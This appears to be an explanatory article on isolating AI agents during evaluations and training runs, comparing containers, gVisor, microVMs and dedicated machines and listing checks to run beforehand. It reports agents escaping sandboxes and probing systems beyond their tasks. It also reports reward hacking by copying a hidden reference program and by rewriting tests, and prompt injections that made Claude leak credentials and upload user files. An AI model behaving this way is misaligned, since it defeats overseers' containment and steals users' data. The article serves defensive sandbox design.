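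The panelists disagreed about whether a standard container is ever enough. Janet Kuo of Google thought it might be fine for agents that only summarize text or do calculations, but that agents that run generated code or shell commands need stronger isolation. Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA made no such exception, and warned that hidden instructions could make even a model that only summarizes text do something harmful. Kuo's distinction is easier to apply, because an evaluator can check whether anything the model writes will run as code. Several speakers work on products that provide separate kernels, but the weakness they describe in a shared kernel is real.

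### The argument for a dedicated machine with no way out

A model has escaped from an ordinary virtual machine, and researchers working with another model broke through a microVM's boundary. For models with such skills, what the physical machine holds and connects to matters as much as the hypervisor. OpenAI now plans for losing a machine or even a whole cluster to an attacker, and wants to leave that attacker few paths out, if any.

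Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that the package service in OpenAI's test environment was unnecessary. He said an agent could instead ask a person or another agent outside the environment for a package, and they could place it in a read-only location. He added that high-security tests normally sit behind a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.

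It is hard to seal a sandbox completely when the agent works over many turns, because the harness has to send commands in and read results back. A team can move the harness and the model onto the sealed machine, but then an escape puts the model's weights at risk. With a commercial model, the harness still has to contact the provider. In practice, "no route out" means one narrow channel to the harness, which the team has to defend as part of the sandbox.

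### What the disagreement is about

None of these arguments supports putting credentials in the sandbox or leaving its network open. The dispute is over how likely a model is to defeat a patched kernel, whether evaluators can predict which trials will involve hostile behavior, and whether deleting the host limits the damage.

The evidence now favours caution about running the strongest models on a shared kernel, since one OpenAI model produced 948 working root exploits. Predicting from its task whether a model will attack something also looks unreliable, because the agents that misused OpenAI's package service began with a spreadsheet task. But those agents attacked a service they had been given access to, so their behaviour doesn't show that ordinary tasks often lead to kernel attacks.

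Evaluators have the most control over how much damage a container failure could do. They can keep secrets off the host, block its network access and delete it after one batch. A container is therefore easiest to justify when its failure would do little damage, and much harder to justify when safety depends on the agent behaving well.

### A text-only test

Suppose a model answers 1,000 history questions and a program compares each answer with an answer key. The model has no tools and none of its output runs as code, so the test needs no container. At its standard level, METR allows such tasks to run without a sandbox.

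The evaluator still has to check that the provider's own web search and code tools are off and that the scorer treats answers as text. If the scorer runs an answer as a program, it needs a sandbox for that step. Inspect's `local` option runs commands directly on the harness's machine. METR blocks it at every level because the commands would have access to the harness's credentials and files.

### A coding benchmark on a disposable virtual machine

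In this trial, a model with its usual safeguards repairs 500 small programs. Each task has a known solution, the images contain all the required software, and the network is off. The team rents virtual machines for the benchmark, gives them no cloud permissions, and keeps the harness outside them.

A hardened container is enough for this trial. With 20 containers on each virtual machine, the team needs 25 machines, and an escape through one kernel can spoil at most 20 results, or 4 percent. Putting five containers on each machine would cut that maximum to 1 percent but require 100 machines.

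Containers can have very different settings, as two Docker commands in teaching slides from UT Austin show. The first gives the container access to the host's whole file system and the Docker socket. The second removes network access and all capabilities, makes the container's files read-only, and limits it to 1 GB of memory and 128 processes. A coding agent would need a writable working directory and probably more memory, but the second command is a good starting point.

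Submitted code can also rewrite the tests so that they all pass, according to the slides. The team should therefore copy the finished program into a new container and run its own copy of the tests there.

A container is enough only if the team would notice an escape or could tolerate a few false scores. If the results will decide whether a company releases a model, or if the model is good at writing exploits, each trial should have its own virtual machine.

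### Large-scale training with package downloads

A training run may start 100,000 episodes, many of which need to install software. A container isn't enough for such a run, even if every task is ordinary programming, because rare failures are likely across that many episodes and training can make them more common by rewarding them.

OpenAI gives an example in which an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a flaw in the set-up, reached the original program and copied it into its answer. It received the reward, which reinforced the behaviour. In one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack, agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on.

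Broken tasks add to the danger, and OpenAI says it can't ensure at this scale that every problem has an intended solution. If 1 percent of the tasks are broken, the agent's only legitimate option in 1,000 of the 100,000 episodes is to give up.

Each episode should have its own kernel. gVisor is a reasonable choice for ordinary models, since Tencent already trains agents in millions of gVisor sandboxes a day. MicroVMs are safer for models with advanced hacking skills. Packages should come from the image or from a read-only store without internet access. A team can apply Keirstead's idea in bulk by collecting the packages that agents failed to install, reviewing the list and adding the acceptable ones before the next run. The team should exclude episodes with suspected escapes or stolen answers from the training data, or the model will learn from them.

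### A hacking test with refusals disabled

Evaluators sometimes switch off a model's refusals and its provider's filters to measure its full hacking ability. The answers to the first three questions are all bad for such a trial, so it needs a virtual machine with few devices, on a dedicated physical machine. The targets should be copies on an internal network with no outside connection.

The UK institute's July test shows why a virtual machine should not be the only safeguard. According to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*, the institute had deliberately disabled the providers' filters. Because the network was open, no agent needed to attack its virtual machine, so the test did not measure how well the machines would have resisted.

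A container isn't enough protection for a trial that measures container escapes, because the agent is trying to break out of it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* describes a nested design. The agent starts in a container with a deliberate weakness, and the secret text it has to find is in an outer sandbox with no known flaws. Reading the text proves that the agent can escape the container, but the agent is still inside the outer sandbox. A model that can find unknown flaws might escape the outer sandbox too, so that sandbox should also be on a dedicated machine.

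METR recommends that a person approve the agent's actions in high-risk runs. This works best when the person has few decisions to make. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93 percent of permission requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. If a trial runs 2,000 commands and 10 of them contact a new system, a reviewer could check those 10 carefully, but probably not all 2,000.

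### A trial beside secrets or other people's runs

An ordinary container is not enough for even a modest coding trial if the server also stores cloud passwords and hosts a colleague's experiments. An escape would expose passwords that work on other systems and put the colleague's experiments at risk without their agreement.

Secrets should be moved out of the container first, because an agent may reach them without escaping it. In February 2026, Anthropic staff tested whether an employee could be tricked into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions but told the agent to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Blocking the address or keeping the credentials out of reach would have prevented the theft, regardless of what the model thought the user wanted.

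Secrets can also be less obvious than a password file. In another experiment, the UK AI Security Institute asked an agent called OpenClaw to find out what it could about its environment. The agent's only network access was to internal proxies for language models. It still identified the institute and the operator's full name, described part of the institute's cloud infrastructure and worked out a timeline of its research. Some of the clues were domain names in network settings and security certificates, so neutral names would have revealed less.

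Each trial on a shared server should have at least its own virtual machine, with the passwords stored on another computer. Products for individual developers often do only part of this. According to the University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI*, Docker's microVM product keeps the token from a Claude login on the host, where the sandbox can't read it. That protects the token from the agent's ordinary commands, but not if the agent escapes to the host. If the team can't move the passwords to another computer, it should run the trial somewhere else.

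### Checks before a run

These conclusions apply only if the sandbox that starts is the one the team chose. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation* recommends describing a sandbox as a list of claims and collecting evidence for each. For example, the claim "No direct network traffic" needs a test that attempts a direct connection and fails to make one.

METR warns evaluators not to assume that gVisor is running. Its standard template selects gVisor, but if a task's author defines a container without naming a runtime, the container usually gets runc. The final configuration shows which runtime was selected. Evaluators can confirm it by comparing the kernel's boot identifier in the sandbox with the host's. If the two match, the sandbox and the host share a kernel.

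To check which limits apply, the team should read the memory, processor and process limits from the container's control group, then run a program that tries to exceed each one. It should do this on a host that is running no other trials, in case a limit is missing.

The harness checks only some of the other settings. The UK AI Security Institute says that Inspect requires Docker 24.0.6 or newer but doesn't check for security updates. Inspect's block on writable host folders doesn't cover privileged mode, host devices or the Docker socket, so someone has to check the configuration for these.

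The team should test what the sandbox can reach over the network by trying, from inside it, to connect to an outside website by domain name and by IP address, the cloud metadata service, another trial and the host's Docker daemon. In an offline trial, every attempt should fail. The team has to repeat the test if it moves the trial, since METR's network guarantees don't apply to Docker on a laptop or to another cloud provider.

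The team should also list what each permitted site lets a visitor do. Anthropic learned this from a flaw in Cowork, which needed access to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher hid instructions and an API key in a file. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the key owner's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now accepts only the sandbox's own token on that route.

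At METR's strict level, a run doesn't start if the system can't apply a required control. Most of these refusals come when the tasks start, not when the evaluator submits them, so METR advises a small run first. If a large set of tasks is split across several workers, one part can already be running when another is refused. For a harness without this feature, a team can write a script that checks the controls and exits before the first call to the model if any check fails.

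Controls can also fail during a run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also building a way to end evaluations when nobody responds. Smaller teams need at least one person who is reachable throughout the run and allowed to stop it. That person should try the stop command on the small test run and check on the host that every sandbox is gone.
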